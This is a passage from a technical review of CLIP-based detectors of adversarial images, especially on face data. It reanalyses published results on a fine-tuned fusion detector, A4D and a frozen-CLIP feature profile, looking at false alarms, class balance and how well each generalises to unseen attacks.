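where pᵢ is the share that the detector gave to the correct class of image i. Only the adapter and the prompt vectors change to reduce this loss.

It is less clear how the two adapted sides come together. In the decision step that Zhang and colleagues describe, each side makes its own prediction and the detector takes a weighted average:

p = w · p_adapter + (1 − w) · p_prompt

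The paper doesn't give the weight w. The adapter path compares the adjusted image embedding f* with fixed, hand-written texts. The prompt path would compare CLIP's original embedding f with the learned texts. Combining the two paths is meant to suppress false alarms that come from only one of them. If the adapter path gives a clean face a 70% chance of being adversarial and the prompt path gives it 20%, an equal average is 45%, so a detector with a 50% threshold accepts the face. In the same way, the detector misses an attack that only one path notices.

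The caption to their diagram suggests a different arrangement. It presents the adapter and the prompts as simplified versions of the fusion model, each with one side fine-tuned and the other frozen. The fusion model would then make a single comparison between f* and the learned texts, which is how Jiang and colleagues combine the two parts. This affects training because the two sides adjust to each other in a single comparison but can learn independently on separate paths.

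Other studies give mixed support for adapting both sides. Gao, Geng and colleagues put an adapter on each side of CLIP and found the combination no better than the image adapter alone. They suggest the two adapters learned redundant or even conflicting information. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with the complete encoder, the adapter alone reached an average precision of 98.27%, compared with 97.40% for the combination. The combination did better only after they removed the encoder's last block, leading by 0.02 points in average precision and by more in accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the fusion detector slightly outperformed both of its parts.

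### Is there room for an attention layer?

Zhang and colleagues also describe a "cross-modal attention layer" in which image features and text features interact before the final decision. An attention layer updates each embedding with an average of others, weighted by how well the embeddings match. *Multi-Modal Adapter for Vision-Language Models* (Seputis, Mihailov and colleagues, 2024) trained such a layer for CLIP that takes in text and image features together and adjusts both.

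The fusion detector's reported size is too small to include a layer like that. Zhang and colleagues give only totals, in millions of trainable weights, but these can be reconstructed from the formulas. The figures in the table are calculated from the dimensions of ViT-L/14, assuming that the adapter's shorter list has 384 numbers, half the length of the embedding.

| Part | Calculation | Weights | Reported |
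|---|---|---|---|
| Image adapter | 2 × 768 × 384 | 589,824 | 0.59 million |
| Prompt vectors | 16 × 768 | 12,288 | 0.012 million |
| Adapter and prompts together | sum of the two | 602,112 | 0.59 million |
| Full-width attention layer | 4 × 768 × 768 | 2,359,296 | – |

Jiang and colleagues explicitly state the same dimensions and report about 602,000 weights for the adapter and prompts together. Khan and Dang-Nguyen report about 590,000 for the adapter and 12,000 for the prompts, which add up to the same total, so the reconstruction is probably right.

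A standard attention layer trains four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, and at full width each would have as many weights as the whole adapter. Yet the reported size of the fusion detector is the same as that of the adapter alone, to two decimal places, and seems to leave out even the prompt vectors. Either the tested detector had no trainable attention layer, or the reported size is wrong. An attention step without weights of its own would also match the reported size, but Zhang and colleagues give no formula for one.

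So the simple design is the most likely. It has an adapter on the image side, learnable prompts on the text side, and either an average or a single comparison at the end. Anyone reproducing the detector would have to try both final steps.

A width of 384 may not be the best choice. Gao, Geng and colleagues compared several widths and found that a quarter of the embedding's length worked best. On ImageNet, a quarter gave 61.33% accuracy and a half gave 60.03%, which is below the 60.46% of CLIP without an adapter. The best width for detecting attacks may be different.

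### Training on 9,999 faces

For the main version of the detector, Zhang and colleagues used 1,999 clean faces from the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs and 8,000 adversarial faces, 1,000 from each of eight attacks (BIM, FGSM, PGD, RFGSM, MIM, DIM, TIM and TIPIM). In their tests on new attacks, they trained the same design on one attack at a time.

Adversarial images outnumber clean ones four to one. A detector that ignored the image would minimise its loss by giving every face an 80% chance of being adversarial, so training is initially biased towards classifying faces as adversarial. Zhang and colleagues set the decision threshold on a 10% validation subset, which can correct for this bias.

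The clean and adversarial faces may also come from different collections. The clean faces are from CelebA, but Zhang and colleagues write that they ran the attacks on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of it. Elsewhere they call the adversarial faces counterparts of the clean ones, so both sets may come from the same images. If they don't, the detector could have learned to tell the two collections apart, which would raise its accuracy on every attack.

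Training used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 16 images. The learning rate rose to 0.002 during the first epoch (one pass through the training set) and then fell along a cosine curve, much as in CoOp. The eight epochs of training come to about 5,000 updates.

Before each update, the training code altered the images at random:

- It cropped each face to between 8% and 100% of its area and enlarged the crop to 224 by 224 pixels.
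- It flipped some of the faces horizontally.
- It applied a Gaussian blur with a kernel 21 pixels wide.

Cropping and blurring are common steps in training image classifiers, because a cropped or blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. They suit adversarial images less well because they can remove much of the attack. The smallest crop of a 256 by 256 face is about 72 pixels across, and the code enlarges it to three times that width, which smooths out fine detail. Blurring removes still more. Even averaging each 3 by 3 patch would reduce random pixel shifts of eight steps to fewer than three. The image keeps its label "Adversarial" even if little of the attack remains. But a detector trained this way can't rely only on the finest detail, which could help with resized or compressed images. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version trained without cropping and blurring, so their effect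 on the detector is unknown.

The reported length of training is inconsistent. The setup gives 8 epochs, but a table lists 240 "training epochs" for the fusion detector and 1,000 for ResNet-18, a conventional network used for comparison. The 240 may be batches, because Zhang and colleagues also write that the loss levelled off within 300 batches, about halfway through the first epoch.

The paper claims that the fusion detector takes fewer resources to train, which is true of the number of weights but not of the time. The detector has about a twentieth as many trainable weights as ResNet-18, but the paper reports that it took 34.8% longer to train. Every image still has to pass through CLIP's large image encoder, and the gradients for the prompts have to pass through the text encoder.

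Zhang and colleagues also list a "curriculum learning framework" among their contributions. Curriculum learning means presenting training examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard, but they describe no such order in their method or experiments.

### Is it an anomaly detector?

Zhang and colleagues present the fusion detector as anomaly detection, which makes CLIP a sensible choice. They want a compact description of clean images, and learning one from scratch would take an enormous and varied collection of photographs, like the one CLIP was trained on. If CLIP's embeddings describe natural images well, training a few hundred thousand new weights might be enough to distinguish attacks from clean images. The detector is also less likely to overfit to one attack than a network trained from scratch, because the rest of CLIP stays frozen and the blend retains part of the original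 embedding.

However, the fusion detector is attack-trained rather than clean-only, because 8,000 of its 9,999 training images are adversarial and labeled as such. Krakover and colleagues classify methods that train on both clean and adversarial examples as supervised, and Jiang and colleagues describe their own very similar design as binary classification.

This is more than a question of names, because the two-class loss produces a different kind of boundary. If w_C and w_A are the embeddings of the "Clean" and "Adversarial" texts, scaled to length one, then a single comparison with a threshold of 50% flags an image when

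f* · (w_A − w_C) > 0

In the space of adapted embeddings, this is a flat boundary with clean images on one side and adversarial images on the other. The clean side has no outer limit, whereas an anomaly detector would enclose the clean images and flag anything outside. If a new attack pushes an embedding away from "Adversarial", the detector assigns a higher probability to the image being clean, however unusual it is. The ReLU can bend the boundary in terms of the original embedding, but the loss doesn't reward closing it around the clean faces. The loss also has no term for compactness, so clean faces can be widely scattered as long as they are on the correct side.

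Deepfake detection offers some evidence that a pre-trained encoder doesn't remove the dependence on training examples. Khan and Dang-Nguyen trained an adapter on images from ProGAN, an older type of generator. According to Jiang and colleagues, its average precision was 99.63% on images from generators of that family and 70.29% on images from commercial tools such as Midjourney. The same kind of adapter trained on images from Stable Diffusion reached 99.08% on the commercial tools. The encoder was the same both times, so the difference must come from the training images. If CLIP alone supplied a compact description of real photographs, the choice of fakes should have mattered much less.

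### What would a clean-only version need?

The same training would not work without the adversarial faces. Every training image would be labelled "Clean", so the adapter could reduce the loss almost to zero by moving all embeddings towards the "Clean" text. The detector would then classify every image as clean.

The developers would need a different objective, such as training the adapter to place clean faces close together and then scoring a new image by its distance from them. They would also have to keep the adapter from mapping every image to nearly the same point, because attacks would then land near the clean faces too. An "Adversarial" prompt can't be learned from clean faces alone, so the developers would have to write one by hand or do without it.

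They would set the threshold on separate clean faces. If they set aside 1,000 of the 1,999 for this and aimed to flag 5%, the false positive rate on new faces would probably be between 3.7% and 6.4%. They would have to choose α, the number of prompt vectors and the length of training without looking at results on attacks. The other 999 faces would be left for fitting the score. That may be enough if CLIP stays frozen, since Krakover and colleagues fit theirs on 200 clean images, but training an adapter would probably take more.

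Another option is to keep the two-class loss and replace the adversarial faces with clean faces to which random noise, blur or compression has been added. This would need no attacks and few changes to the existing code. But the detector would learn to recognise ordinary damage, so it could raise false alarms on poor photographs and miss attacks such as CW, whose changes do not look much like noise.

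## How well does fine-tuned CLIP detect known and unknown attacks?

Zhang and colleagues tested the fusion detector on 106,344 face images, over ten times as many as they used to train it. When trained on all eight attacks, it was 99.87% accurate on seven of them and 99.80% on TIPIM. The adapter without learned prompts scored 99.77% to 99.84%, and the learned prompts without the adapter scored 99.44% to 99.51%.

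All of these results are for known attacks. Zhang and colleagues write that combining the two parts improves generalisation, but they report no results for either part alone on unknown attacks, so the experiment can't show whether the combination helps detect them.

### Training on one attack at a time

When the fusion detector was trained on one of the eight attacks and tested on a different one, its accuracy was at least 98% in 49 of the 56 possible pairs. TIPIM was the test attack in five of the remaining seven pairs and the training attack in the other two.

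The table's second column gives the lowest accuracy on any unknown attack among BIM, FGSM, PGD, RFGSM, MIM and DIM. The last two columns give accuracy on TIM and TIPIM, with macro-F1 in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Trained on | Lowest of the six | TIM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 99.60 | 99.17 (96.99) | 96.47 (89.02) |
| FGSM | 99.53 | 98.39 (94.44) | 94.47 (84.39) |
| PGD | 99.70 | 99.23 (97.20) | 96.51 (89.12) |
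| RFGSM | 99.62 | 99.09 (96.72) | 96.17 (88.26) |
| MIM | 99.53 | 98.72 (95.48) | 95.19 (85.96) |
| DIM | 99.73 | 99.58 (98.45) | 98.28 (94.11) |
| TIM | 98.28 | – | 99.09 (96.69) |
| TIPIM | 97.58 | 99.34 (97.53) | – |

Zhang and colleagues report that the detector trained on FGSM averages 99.80% accuracy and 99.25% macro-F1 on other gradient-based attacks. Over all seven unknown attacks, the averages are 98.83% and 96.40%. The reported accuracy is close to the 99.79% average for the five attacks other than TIM and TIPIM, the two hardest to detect.

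They attribute the weak TIPIM results to a difference between physical and digital attacks, but the texture of the changes is a more likely reason. TIPIM alters the pixels of an image file, as the other seven attacks do, and they list it among their gradient-based attacks. Detectors trained on TIM did better on TIPIM than on any of the six other unknown attacks, and the reverse also held, so the two probably leave similar traces, coarser than those of FGSM.

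Training on DIM worked best, with an average accuracy of 99.55% on the other seven attacks. A developer who could collect examples of only one attack would have had to test the others to know that DIM was a better choice than FGSM.

### How many of the test images were clean?

Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.47% and a macro-F1 of 84.39%. In a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the two figures would be almost the same, so the gap suggests that one class was much smaller than the other. The paper doesn't give the proportion of each class in the test set, but we can infer it from the results.

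Suppose that clean images make up a share c of the test for one attack, and that all the errors are missed attacks, which make up a share m of all the images. Then

accuracy = 1 − m

F1 (clean) = 2c / (2c + m)

F1 (adversarial) = 2(1 − c − m) / (2(1 − c − m) + m)

A clean share of about 7% reproduces the reported figures. The table shows the calculation for two pairs of attacks, using c = 7.06%.

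| | FGSM → TIPIM | BIM → TIPIM |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, from the reported accuracy | 5.53% | 3.53% |
| F1 for clean images | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| F1 for adversarial images | 96.9% | 98.1% |
| Calculated macro-F1 | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| Reported macro-F1 | 84.39% | 89.02% |

The size of the test set also fits. If it contained 1,000 clean faces and 13,168 adversarial ones from each attack, the total would be exactly 106,344, and clean faces would make up 7.06% of the test for any one attack. It also makes sense to treat the errors in these two cases as missed attacks. If Zhang and colleagues used the same clean faces for every attack, false alarms would lower a given detector's accuracy by the same amount on each attack, so false alarms couldn't explain why the FGSM-trained detector scored 99.95% on FGSM and 94.47% on TIPIM.

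With this mix of adversarial and clean faces, a program that answered "adversarial" every time would be about 93% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 48%. The FGSM-trained detector's accuracy on TIPIM is only slightly higher, at 94.47%. However, it catches about 94% of the TIPIM faces and, based on the reported figures, wrongly flags at most about one of the 1,000 clean faces, whereas the program would flag them all.

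### False alarms behind an accuracy of 99.87%

The detector trained on all eight attacks looks worse by the same reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report its TIPIM results to three decimal places, which is precise enough to calculate false alarms and missed attacks separately. The figures in the last two columns are inferred and assume 1,000 clean faces.

| Version | Accuracy on TIPIM | Macro-F1 on TIPIM | False alarms per 1,000 clean faces | Missed TIPIM faces out of 13,168 |
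|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 99.795% | 99.217% | about 19 | about 10 |
| Adapter only | 99.767% | 99.107% | about 23 | about 10 |
| Prompts only | 99.435% | 97.789% | about 69 | about 11 |

The fusion detector's other results support these numbers. Its accuracy on each of the other seven attacks was 99.87%, which is what 19 false alarms and no missed attacks would give. If the test contained more than 1,000 clean faces, the implied number of false alarms would be higher.

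The fusion detector probably caught nearly every attack it had trained on, but flagged about 2% of clean faces as adversarial. Adversarial faces outnumbered clean ones four to one in its training set, which may explain the false alarms. If the validation subset had the same mix, the most accurate threshold would have produced more false alarms than one chosen on a balanced set.

The inferred counts for the fusion detector and the adapter differ by only about four clean faces in 1,000. Another sample of faces, or a training run with a different random seed, could easily reverse this difference. The prompts alone do clearly worse, with more than three times as many false alarms.

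### Alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service uses the FGSM-trained detector to screen uploaded portraits, and one portrait in 1,000 is a TIPIM attack. The detector catches 94% of these attacks, and we assume it also flags 1% of clean portraits. Among 100,000 uploads, it would flag 94 of the 100 attacks and 999 clean portraits, so only about 9% of the flagged portraits would be attacks.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is higher than the rate inferred from the test, but one false alarm among 1,000 faces is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%, and users' photographs probably vary more than CelebA's portraits. If the rate were 0.1%, about 48% of alarms would be real attacks. The detector trained on all eight attacks would miss almost no attacks, but it flags about 1.9% of clean faces, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real attacks.

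A stricter threshold might remove many of those false alarms without missing many more attacks. Zhang and colleagues report neither the AUC nor the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate, so a developer can't tell how much a stricter threshold would help.

### Would a conventional detector have done as well?

Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fusion detector generalises much better than traditional methods to both known and unknown attacks. They compare it with only one other kind of detector, ResNet-18, which was 97.92% accurate on FGSM. They tested none of the feature-based detectors that they criticise, such as LID, and report no results for ResNet-18 trained on one attack and tested on another, so they didn't test whether the fusion detector generalises better than traditional methods to unknown attacks.

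Even the FGSM comparison is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe the test set as 1,999 clean and about 8,000 adversarial faces, the same numbers as in the training set. But the accuracies of the three CLIP versions match their FGSM results on the large test set to two decimal places, so ResNet-18 was probably tested on that set too. If so, its 2.08% error could mean that it missed about 2% of the attacks or flagged about 30% of the clean faces. Zhang and colleagues don't report its macro-F1, which would have helped to distinguish these cases.

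Wang, Xian and colleagues provide some of the missing comparisons in an earlier study, *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023). They used the same eight attacks on CelebA-HQ faces with a budget of 5/255. They trained XceptionNet, another conventional network, on one attack at a time and measured the share of adversarial faces it detected. The table compares those results with the fusion detector's accuracy, both in per cent. The two measures differ slightly, but accuracy is close to the share detected because 93% of the test images are adversarial.

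| Training attack → test attack | XceptionNet, share caught | Fusion detector, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM → PGD | 99.9 | 99.80 |
| FGSM → DIM | 99.7 | 99.53 |
| FGSM → TIM | 49.2 | 98.39 |
| PGD → TIM | 6.8 | 99.23 |
| DIM → TIM | 2.2 | 99.58 |
| TIM → FGSM | 71.3 | 98.45 |
| TIM → PGD | 85.8 | 98.33 |

XceptionNet matched the fusion detector when trained on FGSM and tested on PGD or DIM. Much of the fusion detector's strong performance therefore comes from pairs of training and test attacks that a conventional network can also handle. But after training on DIM, XceptionNet detected only about one in 50 faces attacked with TIM, while the fusion detector missed almost none.

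Wang and colleagues also tested two feature-based detectors, LID and SID. SID uses a wavelet transform to shift a classifier's decision boundary and looks for images whose classification is sensitive to the shift. After training on FGSM, LID had an AUC between 52.5% and 59.3% on the seven other attacks, and SID had an AUC between 63.4% and 85.2%. Both scored highest on TIPIM. The fusion detector's AUC on TIPIM, also after FGSM training, must be at least about 94% if it catches 94% of the attacks with almost no false alarms.

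The fusion detector does better in these comparisons, but the results come from two studies with different images and training procedures. Zhang and colleagues may also have used a different target classifier. The results don't show that CLIP caused the advantage, because the training images may matter just as much.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained XceptionNet without any attack images, using clean faces and copies with artificial noise. One kind of noise shifted each pixel at random, and another shifted whole blocks of pixels together. They designed both kinds after comparing the patterns that attacks leave, so the method still draws on some knowledge of attacks. The training is much like that of the clean-only variant of the fusion detector that keeps the two-class loss.

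With pixel noise alone, the network had an AUC of 64.5% on TIM and 68.6% on TIPIM. Using block noise alone instead raised these to 98.9% and 81.7%, which supports the idea that both attacks leave coarser traces. The full method also used coloured patches, a different final layer and an extra loss term to tighten the boundary around real faces. Its AUC was 96.2% on TIM, 91.7% on TIPIM and at least 98.1% on the other six attacks.

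Changing the training noise raised the AUC on TIM by 34 points with the same network. The blurring and cropping in the fusion detector's training could also have led it to rely on coarser traces. Training XceptionNet with the same blurring and cropping, and CLIP without them, would show how much the encoder contributes.

### The second perturbation size

Zhang and colleagues give two sets of cross-attack results, one for a budget of 5/255 and one for 10/255, but don't say which is which. They write that performance falls by less than 2% when the budget rises, which is true only if the results given so far are for 5/255.

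On that reading, the largest fall in accuracy as the budget increases is 0.39 points, for training on RFGSM and testing on TIM, and the largest fall in macro-F1 is 1.28 points. Accuracy rises in 50 of the 64 combinations of training and test attack. With training on FGSM and testing on TIPIM, it rises from 94.47% to 99.67%. If the labels were reversed, accuracy for this combination would fall by more than five points as the budget increased, and macro-F1 by more than 14.

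The improvement is unsurprising, since stronger changes should be easier to detect. It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector for the larger budget or reused the one trained for the smaller budget. Wang and colleagues found that the training budget matters for XceptionNet. A version trained on FGSM at 5/255 detected every FGSM face at 10/255, but only 54.3% at 3/255 and 9.2% at 2/255. One trained at 10/255 detected 66.2% at 5/255. Attacks fainter than the training examples are harder to detect, and Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the detector on them.

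Very faint attacks may not be worth catching, however. Wang and colleagues tested seven of the eight attacks (all but TIPIM) on ArcFace, a face recognition system, using portraits from another collection. With ArcFace's threshold set for a 1% false acceptance rate, each attack succeeded less than 1% of the time at 5/255. At 10/255, DIM succeeded 82.83% of the time, but FGSM still only 0.05%.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their attacks succeeded. If their images were similar, most of the adversarial faces at 5/255 would have failed to fool their target, and the results at 10/255 would be a better measure of protection. The lowest accuracy at 10/255 for any pair of training and test attacks is 98.21%, for training on FGSM and testing on TIM.

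### Attacks and faces outside the test

The eight attacks are too closely related to support a claim about attacks in general. Wang and colleagues sorted the changes made by seven of them into seven groups by similarity. Three of the groups mixed BIM, RFGSM and DIM, with BIM and RFGSM in nearly equal shares, so these attacks do not each have a distinct pattern. Training on BIM and testing on RFGSM therefore does not show whether the detector can recognize an unfamiliar attack.

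The study includes no CW, DeepFool or Square attacks, although Krakover and colleagues tested frozen CLIP on all three. Testing CW and DeepFool would be especially informative because their changes follow edges in the image and may lack the texture that the fusion detector learned to recognise.

It also leaves out attacks that use a generative network. One of these, AdvMakeup, paints make-up onto a face to fool a recognition system. Wang and colleagues trained four versions of XceptionNet, one each on FGSM, PGD, DIM and TIM, and none of them detected any AdvMakeup faces. These faces also came from CelebA-HQ, so the failure was due to the attack and not to an unfamiliar kind of photograph. The fusion detector might do better, but we can't tell from its results on gradient-based attacks.

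All of the faces come from CelebA or its higher-quality version, CelebA-HQ. Wang and colleagues warn that their own detector failed to detect adversarial CelebA-HQ faces after training on LFW, another portrait dataset. CLIP was trained on far more varied images, which may help it handle a change of dataset, and a simple test on LFW could have checked this.

Even if the clean and adversarial faces came from different versions of CelebA, that difference can't fully explain the high accuracies. It would help equally in detecting every attack, but accuracy on TIPIM falls by several points.

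### Later tests of tuned CLIP detectors

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the fusion detector. Krakover and colleagues don't use it as a baseline. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare their detector, a small network on top of frozen CLIP, with methods based on confidence or on distances between embeddings.

The closest later evidence comes from detectors for a wider range of attacks on face recognition, both physical, such as holding a printed photograph up to a camera, and digital, such as deepfakes. *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2024) had already applied prompt learning with CLIP to a mixture of the two. *FA³-CLIP* (2025) describes a detector that learns general prompts for live and fake faces and also uses frequency information from the image. Its prompts are much like the fusion detector's "Clean" and "Adversarial", since a single pair has to cover every attack.

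*Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) tested FA³-CLIP on a larger dataset, UniAttackData+. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) says the dataset contains 18,250 genuine videos and 54 types of attack, 14 physical and 40 digital. The benchmark measures the average classification error rate, which is the mean of the share of attacks the detector accepts and the share of genuine faces it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

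FA³-CLIP's error rate was 8.26% in the main test and 35.81% on unknown types of attack. The benchmark's own method replaces the single pair of prompts with a tree of prompts that runs from broad to specific descriptions. Its error rates were 7.31% and 14.26%, respectively. The two methods differed little in the main test but greatly on unknown attacks, so results on known attacks are a poor guide to which tuned version of CLIP will generalise.

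These error rates don't carry over directly to faint pixel changes, because a printed photograph and a deepfake differ far more than PGD and BIM do. But they come from tests where the unknown attacks were of a different type from the known ones, and fine-tuning CLIP alone did not keep the error low. The fusion detector has not been tested on unknown attacks that differ this much.

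## Can CLIP detect attacks without being fine-tuned?

Several groups have built detectors from CLIP without fine-tuning it. They keep its encoders frozen and use only the encoders' outputs, which removes one way a detector can become tied to known attacks. This can still happen through the choice of prompts, the method of combining scores, or the small trained network that some detectors add on top.

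### Ten prompts and one score

Krakover and colleagues built A4D, short for Attack- and Architecture-Agnostic Adversarial Detector, from ten phrases about damage or tampering. Among them are "An image with noise", "An image with corrupted pixels", "An image with adversarial perturbations" and "An image that contains tampering". The detector works as follows:

1. CLIP computes the similarity of 200 clean images to each of the ten prompts, which gives a table of 200 rows and ten columns.
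2. Each column is standardised: the detector subtracts the column's mean μⱼ and divides by its standard deviation σⱼ, so that no prompt dominates just because its similarities vary more.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the clean images differ most from one another. This first principal component is a list of ten weights, v₁ to v₁₀.
4. For a new image with similarities u₁ to u₁₀, the score is the weighted sum

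s = Σ vⱼ (uⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Suppose there were only two prompts, and clean images had an average similarity of 0.20 to the first (standard deviation 0.01) and 0.22 to the second (standard deviation 0.02). A new image with similarities of 0.225 and 0.25 lies 2.5 standard deviations above the first average and 1.5 above the second. If both weights are 0.71, its score is 2.8, while the average clean image scores 0.

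All of this takes about nine milliseconds per image on an ordinary graphics card, and no network needs training.

### Why would the main variation among clean images reveal attacks?

Most anomaly detectors, such as those based on the Mahalanobis distance, give extra weight to directions in which clean images hardly vary, because a shift stands out there. A4D does the opposite by using the first principal component. Krakover and colleagues explain that this component captures more of the variation among clean images than any other single direction, but that supports using it to summarise clean images, not to find attacks.

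A better explanation is that the component works roughly as an average. All ten prompts describe some kind of damage. If images that match one prompt tend to match the others, all the weights have the same sign, and the score measures how closely an image matches the damage prompts overall. Clean photographs vary in this score because some are grainier than others, and an attack adds grain. When Krakover and colleagues averaged the ten results as percentiles, the mean AUC was 91.04%, close to the 92.47% for PCA.

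The explanation fails if the prompts are negatively correlated. With two such prompts, the weights are 0.71 and −0.71, so an attack that raises both standardised similarities equally leaves the score unchanged.

Strong positive correlation isn't ideal either, because ten prompts that measure the same thing are little better than one. Suppose scores are normally distributed and an attack raises every standardised similarity by one standard deviation. A single prompt then has an AUC of 76%. Ten prompts reach 83% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 91% if the correlation is 0.2. Krakover and colleagues deliberately chose prompts with low correlations. But at zero correlation, no direction would stand out among the clean images, and the weights would depend on which 200 images the developer chose.

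PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the component. Reversing the signs of all ten weights describes the variation among clean images equally well but turns an AUC of 95% into 5%. A developer could choose the sign without attack examples by requiring the weights to be mostly positive, since the prompts describe damage. Krakover and colleagues don't say how they chose it.

### A4D on seven attacks

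The adversarial images in the main test came from attacks on four ordinary classifiers, not on CLIP. The table gives A4D's AUC in per cent for each target classifier.

| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.64 | 94.70 | 99.24 | 93.80 |
| PGD | 99.67 | 98.01 | 98.16 | 95.38 |
| AutoAttack | 99.75 | 96.79 | 98.39 | 97.87 |
| BIM | 99.44 | 96.27 | 97.76 | 83.18 |
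| CW | 78.03 | 86.27 | 77.31 | 62.83 |
| DeepFool | 77.55 | 85.64 | 78.62 | 63.47 |
| Square | 93.61 | 95.57 | 97.84 | 98.24 |
| Average | 92.53 | 93.32 | 92.47 | 84.97 |

These averages are good for a method that doesn't use the target classifier's internals. The wavelet noise baseline averaged between 73% and 78%. But on ConvNeXt-Tiny, A4D came second to the Mahalanobis detector tuned on each attack, which averaged 88.85%. Without attack-specific tuning, the Mahalanobis detector came within two points of A4D.

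CW and DeepFool were much harder to detect than the other attacks. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUC of 62.83% means a detector with a 5% false positive rate catches only about 12% of the attacks. Even at the best CW result, an AUC of 86.27%, it would catch about 46%.

Krakover and colleagues attribute CLIP's weaker detection of CW and DeepFool to where these attacks change the image. They measured how closely each attack's changes correlated with the edges in the original images, using 200 images per attack made against DeiT-Small. CW and DeepFool had the highest correlations and the lowest AUCs. The researchers argue that because CLIP is sensitive to added noise, changes that follow an object's outline should be harder for it to detect.

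The size of the changes could also explain this pattern. CW and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, whereas FGSM uses its full budget on almost every value, and CLIP's embedding moves further as the budget grows. The comparison can't separate the two causes because it covers only seven attacks, and two of them probably make both the faintest and the most edge-like changes. Enlarging CW's changes to the same Euclidean length as FGSM's would help. If the AUC stayed low, the edges would be the more likely cause.

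Text prompts seem to help detection. Krakover and colleagues also tried a detector without prompts, which measures how close an image's embedding is to the point where they expect attacked embeddings to end up. Its AUC on Tiny-ImageNet averaged about 82%, ranging from 66.31% for CW to 93.87% for FGSM. This detector assumes that all attacks push embeddings to roughly the same place, while ten prompts can respond to several kinds of change.

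### What went into choosing the prompts?

Attack examples influenced A4D's design in two places.

Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by hand according to how well they performed on a validation set. "An image with noise" separates clean from adversarial images well for most attacks, while "A noisy image", which means the same thing, hardly separates them for any. A developer who relied on meaning alone could easily have picked the wrong prompt, and would have needed adversarial images to find out. The result also suggests that a prompt works because its embedding points in a useful direction, which its wording doesn't reliably predict.

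They chose PCA by comparing it with three alternatives on clean and adversarial validation images. The adversarial ones came from attacks on DeiT-Small.

| Attack | Maximum | Minimum | Mean | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.25 | 93.07 | 98.63 | 99.24 |
| PGD | 98.54 | 89.84 | 97.44 | 98.16 |
| AutoAttack | 98.63 | 89.73 | 97.61 | 98.39 |
| BIM | 97.99 | 85.66 | 96.81 | 97.76 |
| CW | 74.70 | 69.01 | 75.19 | 77.31 |
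| DeepFool | 76.22 | 69.75 | 76.86 | 78.62 |
| Square | 95.35 | 88.05 | 94.77 | 97.84 |
| Average | 91.53 | 83.58 | 91.04 | 92.47 |

The PCA column matches the DeiT-Small column in the main results to two decimal places on all seven attacks. Two separate sets of images would almost never produce the same figures. Either the validation and test images were the same or one column was copied from the other, so the DeiT-Small figures aren't an independent test.

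Choosing PCA helped little, since a developer who had settled on the maximum or the mean in advance would have lost about a point on average. Selecting the prompts may have helped much more, but Krakover and colleagues don't report how A4D performs with ten plausible, unscreened prompts.

The validation comparison includes all seven attacks, so they all count as known. A4D largely carries over to the other three classifiers, which are new targets, but the study has no result for an unknown attack. An experiment could provide that result by choosing the prompts with only FGSM images and then testing on CW, DeepFool and Square.

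### A profile of responses to everyday prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used 70 prompts that describe ordinary things rather than noise or tampering. The prompts cover seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. The idea is that an attack that moves an image's embedding changes its similarity to many texts at once, and the resulting similarities don't fit together the way a clean image's do.

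From the 70 similarities and a few additional measurements, the method computes 43 features:

- Category statistics supply 30. For each of the seven categories there are four numbers: the total of the positive similarities, the mean, the spread and the maximum. Two more describe how evenly the totals are divided among the categories and how far the first leads the second.
- Eight come from a graph that links each prompt to the prompts with the most similar text embeddings.
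- Two are residuals, squared Mahalanobis distances between the image's similarities and those of clean images, one for each of the two strongest categories.
- Two measure stability, meaning how much the embedding and the similarities move when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast.
- The last is the length of the image embedding.

The main graph feature adds up the disagreements between linked prompts. If A is the strength of each link, it equals

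E = ½ ΣΣ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

Suppose a link connects "a dog" and "a wolf". If the image's similarities to these phrases are 0.25 and 0.24, the squared difference is 0.0001. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.28 and 0.20, the squared difference rises to 0.0064, which is 64 times as large. One such pair is weak evidence of an attack, but many of them together raise E noticeably.

The differences between categories are small. In an example for one CIFAR-10 image, the entropy of the seven category shares is 1.923, compared with 1.946 for an even split, and the top two categories differ by about one percentage point. The detector therefore has to identify attacks from slight variations in nearly equal shares, and it uses a trained network to do this.

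That network has three hidden layers and about 52,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the fusion detector. It learns from images labelled clean or adversarial, so the method is trained on attacks even though CLIP stays frozen. The attacks target CLIP itself by changing which class prompt an image matches best.

### Training on PGD and testing on other attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate detector for each attack and got AUCs from 91.04% to 99.95% across three datasets and three encoders. They then trained on PGD and tested on four other attacks. Each average in the table covers nine combinations of dataset and encoder, and all figures are percentages.

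| Test attack | Trained on the same attack, average AUC | Trained on PGD, average AUC | Trained on PGD, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 | 92.2–99.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 | 92.4–99.5 |
| CW | 98.1 | 94.5 | 90.4–98.7 |
| Flow | 99.6 | 92.8 | 90.1–96.6 |

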